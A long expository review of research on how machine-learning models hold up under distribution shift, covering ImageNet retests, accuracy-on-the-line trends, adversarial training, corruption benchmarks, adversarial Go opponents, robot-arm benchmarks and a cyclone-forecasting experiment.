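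Researchers had compared and tuned models on these two test sets for almost ten years, but Recht and colleagues found no sign that any resulting leakage had mainly produced models suited to those particular pictures. If it had, the later models should have gained little on new ones. However, the researchers could not rule out that leakage had reduced every model's accuracy on new pictures by a similar amount.

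"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that its new test pictures were slightly harder than the originals. To check how much selection matters, the paper compares three versions of the test drawn from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. The versions differ in how consistently paid workers had recognised the object in each picture. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the version with the least agreement, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the most. Small choices in building a test can move scores as much as years of progress in model design.

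In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in a wider range of conditions. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's standard accuracy against its accuracy under a distribution shift. They stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, where a fixed difference in accuracy means more, and fitted a straight line. R² measures the fit, and is 1 if the line accounts for all the variation in accuracy under the shift and 0 if it accounts for none.

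For satellite images, models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 were tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018, counting only the region where each model did worst. Across 162 models, the line relating standard test scores to scores on the later pictures had an R² of 0.984. For 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, R² was 0.996. In several of the datasets, training for longer, adding data of the same kind or changing the settings moved models along the line but rarely off it. The fit was looser for photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, with an R² of 0.881 for models already trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

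Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they do not present it as the true explanation. In the model, every picture has a difficulty and every classifier a single level of skill. A new test changes the difficulties for all classifiers, but skill still determines which does best. If the difficulties follow a bell curve, the two sets of accuracies lie on a straight line after the same kind of rescaling.

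This account would fail if classifiers had several separate skills that the standard test could not distinguish, and results from D'Amour and colleagues suggest that they do. Among 100 BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a model's accuracy on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its accuracy on a different kind. For instance, a model that handled misspellings well was not reliably better at handling negation.

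The mathematical explanation in Miller and colleagues has a similar limit, because it assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, the relationship can break down. A stress test aimed at a suspected weakness lies between these two cases, so a trend found under natural shifts may not hold for it.

### Where the trend weakens or reverses

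Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the trend. R² fell to 0.44 when they added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, but rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the pictures, for example by making neighbouring points vary together. A shift that alters this pattern may therefore weaken the trend, as their theory predicts.

The medical dataset Camelyon17 was a more serious exception. The task is to recognise tumours in images of breast-cancer tissue, and the shifted test uses images from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differ. Models with 95% accuracy on the standard test ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new hospital. Large differences remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so the model's design mattered as well as the random seed.

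A higher standard score sometimes goes with a lower score under shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined Camelyon17 in more detail. (ID and OOD mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or standard and shifted conditions.) They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each many times, varying the seed and the length of training, to produce 1,000 models. In nearly all of the ten groups, models with slightly higher standard accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital.

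The differences in standard accuracy were small, so the researchers also used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features. This gave a wider range of scores and a clearer pattern. Standard accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital rose together up to a point, after which standard accuracy kept rising while accuracy at the new hospital fell. The curve resembles the one for over-optimised reward models, although here the decline appeared under changed conditions.

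Teney and colleagues attribute such reversals to features that help in one setting and mislead in another, like the colours in Colored MNIST. They found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets. The pattern was clear in a dataset that tests classifiers of research papers on later papers, and in one that pairs types of bird with particular backgrounds. In both, choosing the version of a model with the highest standard accuracy often meant lower accuracy under shift.

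An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues argue that it compared too narrow a range of models. When they kept only their models with the longest training and pooled all ten groups, the falling trend in their own data disappeared too. The remaining models had similar standard accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital.

The clearest Camelyon17 pattern comes from models trained to be unusually diverse, so it does not show how often an ordinary developer would face the trade-off. The results on five further datasets partly answer this objection because they come from models trained with well-known methods. Together, the studies support the conclusion that models with higher standard scores usually also perform better under mild, natural shifts, but a developer cannot detect the exceptions from standard scores.

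A single correlation can also hide differences between stressors. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a 2025 benchmark, compares the standard and shifted rankings of 3,000 image-network designs separately for each kind of shift. It uses Kendall's τ, which reflects how often two rankings put a pair of models in the same order. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.6 means that the rankings agree on 80% of pairs. Most of the other evidence comes from image classifiers built in 2022 or earlier, and it is uncertain how well those figures apply to today's much larger general-purpose models.

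### How a trend and a wide spread fit together

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because they come from comparing different sets of models. Suppose a developer trains a small, a medium and a large network twice each, changing only the random seed between the two runs.

| Invented network | Standard score of both copies | Stress score, first copy | Stress score, second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
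| Small | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Large | 90% | 60% | 70% |

Across all six models, the correlation between standard and stress scores is about 0.85. A buyer choosing between the small and large networks should take the large one. But the buyer cannot use the standard score to choose between the two large copies, which differ by 10 points under stress. The weaker large copy does no better under stress than the stronger medium one.

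Among the image models trained by D'Amour and colleagues, BiT scored higher than ResNet-50 on the standard test and on all five stress tests. On pixelated pictures it led by 35.8 points, or about 3.5 points for each point of its lead on the standard test. Copies of ResNet-50 typically differed by 0.1 point on the standard test, which at that rate would account for a difference of about 0.35 points on pixelated pictures. The standard deviation between copies on those pictures was 2.4 points, so most of the variation had some other source.

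A high R² can be misleading because adding very weak models to a plot usually raises it, even if the spread among the best models stays the same. Developers choosing a system to release mostly compare good models with similar scores, and the standard test helps least with that comparison. Even when the trend is reliable, developers can't predict the size of the drop until someone has tested several models under the shift and fitted the trend line.

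### Models that pass the same tests but measure differently

Two models with similar scores on several tests may still not be interchangeable. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two simple models to estimate air temperature from other sensors. Both used humidity readings, and each also used two chemical sensors that the other did not. Žliobaitė trained them on the first 60% of a series of readings, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the rest, by which time the relationship between the sensors and temperature could have changed.

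The two models had similar average errors on both the training and the later data. They were also similarly *calibrated*, meaning their uncertainty ranges contained the true temperature about equally often. When Žliobaitė added random noise to the inputs, their errors grew in much the same way. But the gap between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature.

Suppose one of two models reads 1 degree too high on cold days and 1 degree too low on hot days, while the other does the reverse. Their average errors are equal. If a weather station replaced the first with the second, cold days would seem 2 degrees colder and hot days 2 degrees hotter, although the weather had not changed. This may not matter for a rough forecast, but it could spoil a long-term record.

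When people will treat a model's output as a measurement, Žliobaitė recommends training several acceptable versions of the model and checking how closely they agree. The experiment covers only two models and one dataset, and the models used different inputs, which is a larger change than a new seed. The problem did not show up in the overall averages, including those from the noise test, but an evaluator could also have found it by breaking down the errors by temperature, since a gap of this kind means at least one model's error depends on temperature.

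### A proxy that ranks training data wrongly

Developers also use proxies before a system is finished, for instance to choose training data. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) tested whether a score from a language model's initial training, or *pretraining*, ranks datasets correctly for a later task under changed conditions. The score mainly reflected how well a model predicted the next symbol in new sequences from its own dataset. A high score means the model has found a lot of regularity in the data, which may or may not help with the later task.

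Li generated two artificial datasets to separate these possibilities. Dataset A had highly repetitive background patterns, but only 10% of its sequences contained the cue needed for the later task. Dataset B had a less regular background, and 95% of its sequences contained the cue. Li trained a small language model on each dataset, froze each model, and then trained a small classifier on its internal representations to perform the task. The final test changed the background patterns but not the meaning of the cue.

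Dataset A scored higher on the proxy for all three random seeds. In the shifted test, dataset B did better for two seeds, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and A did better for the third by 0.6 points. When Li made the cue equally common and equally reliable in both datasets, A kept its large lead on the proxy, but accuracy under shift became nearly equal. When Li instead made the backgrounds equally regular, A lost its lead on the proxy. The proxy score therefore depended mainly on the background.

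Li presents this as a counterexample to the claim that such a proxy must rank datasets correctly, and does not claim that the error is common. The experiment used small models, artificial data and three seeds, and the datasets were designed to make the proxy and task performance diverge. Dataset A also gave the classifier far fewer useful examples to learn from, with about 5,000 sequences containing the cue compared with 47,500 in dataset B. A developer choosing real training data would need to check whether the regularities that raise the proxy are also the ones the later task requires.

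## Why preparing for known stresses can leave others open

Preparing for an expected stressor, such as by training on blurred pictures, usually helps with that stressor, but its effect on others is harder to predict. A simple model of a forest shows that a design can handle surprises badly because it fits the expected hazard so closely. Experiments on image classifiers and Go programs have also found that preparing for one stressor can weaken performance under others, though in some cases the protection carried over to them.

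### A forest laid out for the expected sparks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, describe a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each cell is empty or holds a tree. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it by a chain of neighbouring trees; otherwise nothing burns. The yield is the share of the grid that still holds trees after the fire, averaged over the places the spark might land. The forester knows how likely the spark is to land on each cell, perhaps from records of past fires, and arranges the trees to maximise the yield.

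Random planting works only up to a certain density, beyond which most trees form one connected mass that a single spark can burn. Carlson and Doyle instead add trees one at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield. This produces a dense forest divided by firebreaks (lines of empty cells), with yields above 0.9. The firebreaks are closer together where sparks are more common, so the patches of trees there are smaller.

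The layout works very well as long as sparks follow the expected pattern. But a single tree in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch, and sparks in unexpected places reach the large patches. If sparks fall evenly on a forest designed for a bell-shaped pattern, large fires become more common than small ones. In a randomly planted forest, the distribution of fire sizes does not depend on where sparks fall. Carlson and Doyle use the term *highly optimized tolerance* for designs that are robust to the hazards they anticipate and very sensitive to flaws and surprises.

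Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived a formula for the best patch size, s, at each point in the forest:

s = (ag / p)^(d/(d+1))

Here p is the density of sparks at that point, a is the cost of a unit of firebreak, g is a constant that depends on the shape of the patches, and d is the number of dimensions. The formula balances the greater loss of trees per fire in larger patches against the extra firebreak that smaller patches need. In two dimensions, the combined cost per unit of area is ps + 2ag/√s, which is lowest when s = (ag/p)^(2/3). If sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one area than in another, its patches should be 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times as large.

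Suppose sparks are 1,000 times as common in the western half of a forest as in the eastern half. One forester divides the west into patches that each cover 0.1% of the whole forest, and the east into patches of 10%. A second forester uses the same total length of firebreak to divide an identical forest into equal patches of about 0.33%. The table gives the average share of each forest that one fire burns.

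| Where the spark is likely to land (invented example) | Patches fitted to the expected sparks | Equal patches |
|---|---|---|
| West 1,000 times as likely, as expected | 0.11% | 0.33% |
| Both halves equally likely | 5.05% | 0.33% |
| East 1,000 times as likely | 9.99% | 0.33% |

Fitting the patches to the expected sparks saves 0.22% of the forest per fire. If the sparks become evenly spread, the same layout loses 4.7% more than equal patches would. In the incomplete-proxy theorem, losses came from attributes that the proxy left out. Here the forester measures exactly what matters, the surviving trees, and the loss comes from a wrong assumption about how the sparks would be spread.

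Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any specific system, including real forests. In the version that Newman and colleagues solved, fires above a given size become about 32 times as rare when that size is multiplied by ten, while the records they cite for real forest fires imply a factor of about three. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle confirm the patch-size formula but add that it assumes patch sizes vary smoothly, which is not true where firebreaks are sparse. The factor of 100 is therefore only a rough guide when a few large patches fill the part of the forest where sparks are rare. All the versions they compare have small patches where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare.

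### The price of avoiding very large fires

Newman and colleagues argue that maximising the average yield is risky even if the spark pattern never changes, because the best layout still allows an occasional disastrous fire. They therefore replaced the yield with a measure that penalises large losses more than proportionally. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, the value of the outcome is

u = (1 − s)^α / α

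With α = 1, this is the ordinary yield apart from the cost of firebreaks. Lower values of α represent a forester who is more averse to risk. With α = −1, for example, the value is −1 if nothing burns, −2 if half the forest burns and −100 if 99% burns. For any negative α, the value falls to minus infinity if everything burns.

Newman and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with a bell-shaped pattern of sparks. The mean yield was 0.904 for the ordinary design, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. The last two designs eliminated total losses and made other very large fires much rarer, while lowering the average yield by 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. They warn that the loss of yield could be larger in other models, or where firebreaks cost more.

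They also conjecture, but did not test, that the cautious design would do better if the spark pattern changed or a firebreak had a gap, because its largest patches are smaller. The equal patches in the invented example make this plausible, but those patches come from a much cruder rule than the risk-averse formula. A forester who knew only that the pattern might change would still have to decide how much yield to give up.

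### Image classifiers trained against one kind of attack

An *adversarial attack* on an image classifier alters a picture, often slightly, to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack their own training pictures and teach the model to classify the altered pictures correctly. Developers have to choose which kind of attack to train on, much as the forester has to assume a pattern of sparks.

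*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-UA, a test of how well models withstand attacks they weren't trained on. Developers may train on either of two common kinds of attack, one that limits the change to any single pixel value and one that limits the overall size of the change. The test then applies six other kinds, including warping the picture and adding calculated patterns of fog or snow. The score for each attack combines a model's accuracy at six strengths and compares it with the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack, which counts as 100. Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

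The table shows results for models trained on the per-pixel attack at increasing strength.

| Strength of the attack in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score on the attack used in training | Mean score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
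| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some training on the known attack greatly improved performance on the held-out attacks. Between strengths 4 and 32, however, the score on the known attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1 while the mean on the held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Even the most heavily trained model still did better on the held-out attacks than a model with no defence. The pattern was similar for the over-optimised reward models, where both measures improved at first but later only the one being optimised did.

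Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, which could explain part of the decline but probably not all of it. A model trained on the other common attack was even less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 68.3%, and still averaged 50.5 on the held-out attacks. The choice of training attack therefore mattered as well as its strength. A developer who compared models only on the per-pixel attack would have picked the one that scored 89.1 on that attack and 37.5 on the held-out attacks over another that scored 79.6 and 50.7.

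Training on both common attacks together took twice the computation and raised the best held-out mean only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which blends several random alterations of each training picture and uses no attacks, raised the mean for a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2. That is well below what adversarial training achieved, but AugMix did not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### A theory of when protection extends to unforeseen attacks

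Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked under what conditions a developer could expect such protection. They describe an attack by the set of altered pictures it can produce from each original. If the training attack could also produce every picture that the later attack can, the model's worst-case error under the later attack cannot be higher than under the training attack. They call an attack unforeseen if it can produce all the training attack's pictures and others as well.

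Their theory concerns the *features* that a network extracts from a picture before it produces an answer. They define *variation* as the largest difference an attack can cause between the features of two altered versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures. If variation under the unforeseen attack is small, the attack cannot change the answers much, so the loss from moving to that attack is small too. A developer cannot measure this variation without knowing the attack, so they link the two attacks with an *expansion function*, which gives an upper limit on variation under the unforeseen attack for each level of variation under the known one.

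Suppose the expansion function multiplies by three. If a known attack changes the features by at most 2 units on average, the unforeseen attack changes them by at most 6. Training that lowers the first limit to 0.5 also lowers the second to 1.5, even though the developer has never seen the unforeseen attack. Without an expansion function, there is no such guarantee. The simplest case is a model trained only on unaltered pictures. With only one version of each picture to compare, the variation is zero, regardless of how much an attack could change the features.

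Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists for certain simple linear features when attacks differ in how they limit changes to pixel values. For neural networks they have only measurements, which were consistent with a similar relationship among such attacks. They acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict actual losses poorly.

They also tried penalising variation during training. On CIFAR-10, one network trained on the per-pixel attack classified 2.5% of pictures correctly under every attack in a varied set. The penalty raised this to 12.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.8% to 72.9%. Combining the penalty with training on changes chosen for their visual similarity to the original gave a better trade-off in one setting. Accuracy against the whole set rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only 1.5 points.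 However, accuracy against the per-pixel attack alone fell from 38.8% to 31.4%.

### Corruptions that do not resemble the training pictures

Most damage to pictures is accidental and comes from noise, blur or bad weather. Developers prepare for this with *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training pictures to the training data. ImageNet-C, long the usual benchmark for such problems, applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to ImageNet pictures. Developers usually keep those exact corruptions out of their training.

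Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution may not be enough. They trained models on small pictures altered in various ways, none of which was a blur, and tested them on motion blur. Models trained on shifted or otherwise geometrically altered pictures did much better than a model trained on clean pictures, but models trained on pictures with changed colours did not. Shifted copies of a picture laid over one another look like motion blur, so the first group had in effect trained on something similar to the test.

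To check how general this was, the researchers used a network's internal features to measure the distance between each corruption and the nearest alteration used in training. Across 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, errors were generally fewer when this distance was smaller. The rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Even a small share of training pictures similar to a corruption was often enough to reduce errors on it.

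They then created 30 new corruptions and kept ten that were as unlike ImageNet-C as possible. They matched the two sets in overall difficulty, so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on each. The table gives average error rates for that network and for three kinds of augmentation.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
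| Patch Gaussian (random noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (blends of random alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| AutoAugment (alterations chosen by an automated search) | 55.0% | 55.7% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C, each with an error rate almost 9 points below ordinary training. On the dissimilar corruptions, Patch Gaussian's advantage shrank to 1.1 points and AugMix's to 5.3. All the augmentation methods that Mintun and colleagues tested did worse on these corruptions than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Five models that relied mainly on other techniques showed no consistent decline, which supports the explanation that the augmentation methods did worse because these corruptions were unfamiliar rather than harder.

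These losses are milder than the reversal on ImageNet-UA. Narrow preparation gave little protection against unfamiliar corruptions on average, but it did not leave the models worse off than ordinary training. The averages also depend heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes. Without two of the ten new corruptions, the average advantage of Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have almost vanished.

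### Go programs that keep losing to new opponents

KataGo, a free program, plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained only to exploit the blind spots of such programs. According to the paper, nobody was known to have exploited these weaknesses before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo. One opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo by creating ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged. The opponent otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

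Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had added positions with such rings to the program's training, and the resulting version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended version, using only 8% as much computation as the defence had. It then won 92% of games with only a slightly changed strategy. They also found a different attack that did not use rings.

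A more thorough defence used nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defence's computation, beat it in 81% of games when the program searched a moderate amount before each move. With eight times as much searching, the program lost only 4% of games to this attacker. But another attacker, trained with 26% of the defence's computation, won 42% of games even when the program searched far more deeply.

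The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the old design was the cause. The new program reached top human level, but it lost 78% of its games against an attacker adapted to it.

People saw the new ring attacks as much like the old ones and no harder to defend against. The programs did not generalise across them in the same way, so a developer cannot assume that stressors that look alike to a person are alike for a system. Mintun and colleagues at least partly avoided this problem by measuring similarity with a network's own features.

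An attacker that trains against a finished program is a much tougher test than a fixed stressor. The Go results show what a determined opponent can find, but not how often ordinary, unplanned changes would cause a failure. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Over their nine rounds of attack and defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

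### When protection carries over

The results so far suggest that protection is most likely to carry over when the new stressor is within or close to the range covered in training. Mathematical results support this in some narrow cases. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 survey, explains that making a classifier more resistant to the worst small change also provably makes it more resistant to random noise. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier work on attacks that differ only in how they limit changes to pixel values, where training against the two extremes can also protect against the attacks in between.

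Defending against one method of finding harmful changes to a picture can also protect against others. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) added a small trained component to existing image networks to defend them against one attack method, then tested them with a separate suite of attacks. Under the new suite, one large network's accuracy rose from 1.8% to 60.1%, while the smallest network reached about 30% or less. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) likewise reports better accuracy on an attack absent from training, after a second network had tried to restore the pictures. Both results concern new ways of calculating changes to a picture, which is probably a smaller step than moving from pixel changes to fog or warping.

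The other factor is breadth of training, because a varied training set is more likely to contain something close to a new stressor. This fits AugMix's better results on dissimilar corruptions. *Generalist++* (2025) trained several specialised learners on different tasks and combined them into one model, which resisted unseen corruptions better than the methods it was compared with. Robot-control models have also gained from more varied training on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark.

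Testing a model against only one strength of a stressor can also make its protection look broader than it is. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one model's advantage over another could disappear when the same kind of shift became only slightly stronger, even among large pretrained models. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that a model trained on one attack seemed to withstand mild warping but failed when the warping increased.

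The image experiments from 2019 to 2022 mostly used models trained on much narrower data than current ones. Large models now learn from pictures collected across the web, which already include fog, blur and compression damage, so many of the corruptions in the older tests are no longer new to them. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even in web data, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models and 19 people who viewed the pictures briefly in a laboratory.

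Average accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C, and the models differed more from one another. This was partly because the researchers chose distortions that challenged existing models and set the highest intensity so that either people or one particular model could only guess, which makes the comparison with people more informative. In earlier studies, people handled unfamiliar distortions better than models, but here the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants.

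That is the strongest evidence here that broad training can protect a system against stressors it did not include, but only if the distortions were new to the models. Li and colleagues could not inspect every training picture, but they easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a large collection of web images. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, their own set was further from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C was (about 40). Their distortions were therefore probably less familiar to the models, but some models may still have seen something similar.

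## Robots, weather models and software agents under changed conditions

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, a robot, a weather model or a software agent works through many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. Researchers have stress-tested all of these systems, and the share of their performance that they kept varied widely with the system and the change in conditions.

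### Robot arms with near-perfect scores

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into arm movements. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks, and several succeed more than 95% of the time.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on LIBERO tasks, changing one condition at a time. They moved the camera overlooking the scene, started the arm in a different position, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting or the background, blurred the images, and added or displaced objects. The goal stayed the same, so a good model should still have reached it. The table gives success rates for five of the models.

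| Model | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 67.7% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 25.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT kept 95% of its standard score when the background changed but only 38% when the arm started from a different position. Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered scores by an average of 62 points and changing the starting position by 60, compared with 25 for rewording the instruction and 23 for changing the background. Not all of the changes were small, though Fei and colleagues describe them as modest. Some turned the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees, while others moved it to as much as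 twice its original distance.

The standard score was little help in choosing among the best models. Six of the ten scored between 94% and 98% on the standard test, but between 4.3% and 59.7% with a moved camera. π0-FAST scored only 85.5% on the standard test but beat all six with a moved camera. The standard score was useful for identifying the weakest models, since the two with the lowest standard scores also did worst with a moved camera.

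Part of the difference comes from the models' cameras. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, which keeps a close view of the objects even when the scene camera moves. A version without the wrist camera scored only 16.8% when the scene camera moved, although its training also differed somewhat. Three models still succeeded on 43% to 67% of tasks when the researchers blacked out only the scene camera, but success fell almost to zero when they blacked out both cameras.

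Some models also seem to have memorised where objects usually stand. Success fell sharply when the researchers moved the target, but extra objects on the table hardly affected five of the models. Memorised positions explain both results, because a model that reaches for a memorised position can ignore extra objects without recognising the target.

Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, and its success rate was consistently lower than it would have been if the two changes had independent effects. For example, a model that keeps 80% of its standard score with a moved camera and 50% with a changed starting position would keep 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% with both if the effects were independent. A developer who tests each stressor separately may therefore be too optimistic about how a model will perform in a room where both the camera and the lighting have changed.

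### Robots that ignored their instructions

Rewording the instruction reduced the models' success relatively little, which could mean that they understood many phrasings of the same request. In one of two checks of this, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well as before on the group of LIBERO tasks that varies the objects, and its success fell substantially only on the group of long tasks.

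Next, they changed the goal. For example, a robot originally told to pick up the alphabet soup was now told to pick up the tomato sauce in the same scene. The success rate dropped almost to zero, and the robot usually fetched the original object. In one case, it was told to pick up the butter but picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task.

The models had largely learned which action goes with which scene. In the standard test, a model can often infer the task from the scene, so it can score highly without using the instruction. A rewording test cannot detect this, because the correct action stays the same. A model that ignores the instruction fails when the goal changes, because the correct action changes too. OpenVLA-OFT did lose 15.6 points in the rewording test, so it must have used the instruction in some tasks, probably the longer ones.

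### Training on the changed conditions

The researchers turned their tests into a public benchmark of 10,030 tasks, also called LIBERO-Plus. They started with 14,000 candidates and removed those that all or most of the models they tried could solve. This makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of the same changes, though the difference was small for OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 59.7% with a moved camera in the first study and 56.4% on the final benchmark.

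They also generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations under changed conditions and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. The demonstrations covered extra objects and changes in camera position, lighting, background, wording and picture noise. None covered new starting positions for the arm. Displaced targets were also left out, because the automatic method of producing demonstrations was unreliable for them. The table compares the further-trained model with a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained only on standard demonstrations.

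| LIBERO-Plus category | Standard demonstrations only | With demonstrations under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Picture noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Objects added or displaced | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Arm starts elsewhere | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| All tasks, including lighting and background | 67.9% | 79.5% |

Changing the arm's starting position is the closest this experiment comes to a held-out stressor. The extra training helped a little, but the model still succeeded only about 30% of the time. UniVLA, which had none of this training, scored 46.2% on the same tasks.

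The 55.6% score measures how well a model performs with camera positions missing from its LIBERO demonstrations. The 92.8% score is closer to a standard test score, because that model was trained with moved cameras, at angles 5 degrees away from those in the test. The higher score is still a gain for anyone whose camera might get knocked out of place.

The total score can hide this difference. About half of the 11.6-point rise comes from the camera tasks. Tasks with changed starting positions make up about 15% of the benchmark, so a model that solved only a fifth of them and every other task would still score about 88%. To compare two totals, a reader needs the score for each category and a list of the changes each model trained on.

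A public benchmark also stops being a held-out test for developers who train only on standard demonstrations, because they can use its scores to choose which model to publish. If every paper reports results on the same seven changes, the field will tend to keep designs that handle those seven. The scores would still measure progress on those changes, but they would be a weaker guide to how robots handle anything else.

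### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Evaluators rarely know everything a model's training data contained. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by removing a hazard from the training data themselves. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and can forecast several days ahead when each prediction is fed back into it. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

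Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. The researchers removed every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which eliminated nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong cyclones. In two further versions, they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin.

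They trained five copies of the network on each version of the data, starting each copy from different random values. They then tested the copies on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
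| Strong cyclones removed worldwide | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed from one basin | In that basin, weaker than with all the data but much better than after worldwide removal |

The models trained without any strong cyclones barely predicted pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the fully trained models and the control models reached pressures below 970 hPa, but every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on those models would have expected a moderate storm and had no sign that the forecast was unreliable.

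Standard measures did not reveal the problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong ones. The control rules out a shortage of data as the cause. Random variation in training is also unlikely to be the cause, because none of the five copies forecast pressures as low as the lowest observed. A few forecasts did drop to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

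The reduced training data still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low, but these did not help the models with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture, and the two kinds differ in how wind relates to pressure.

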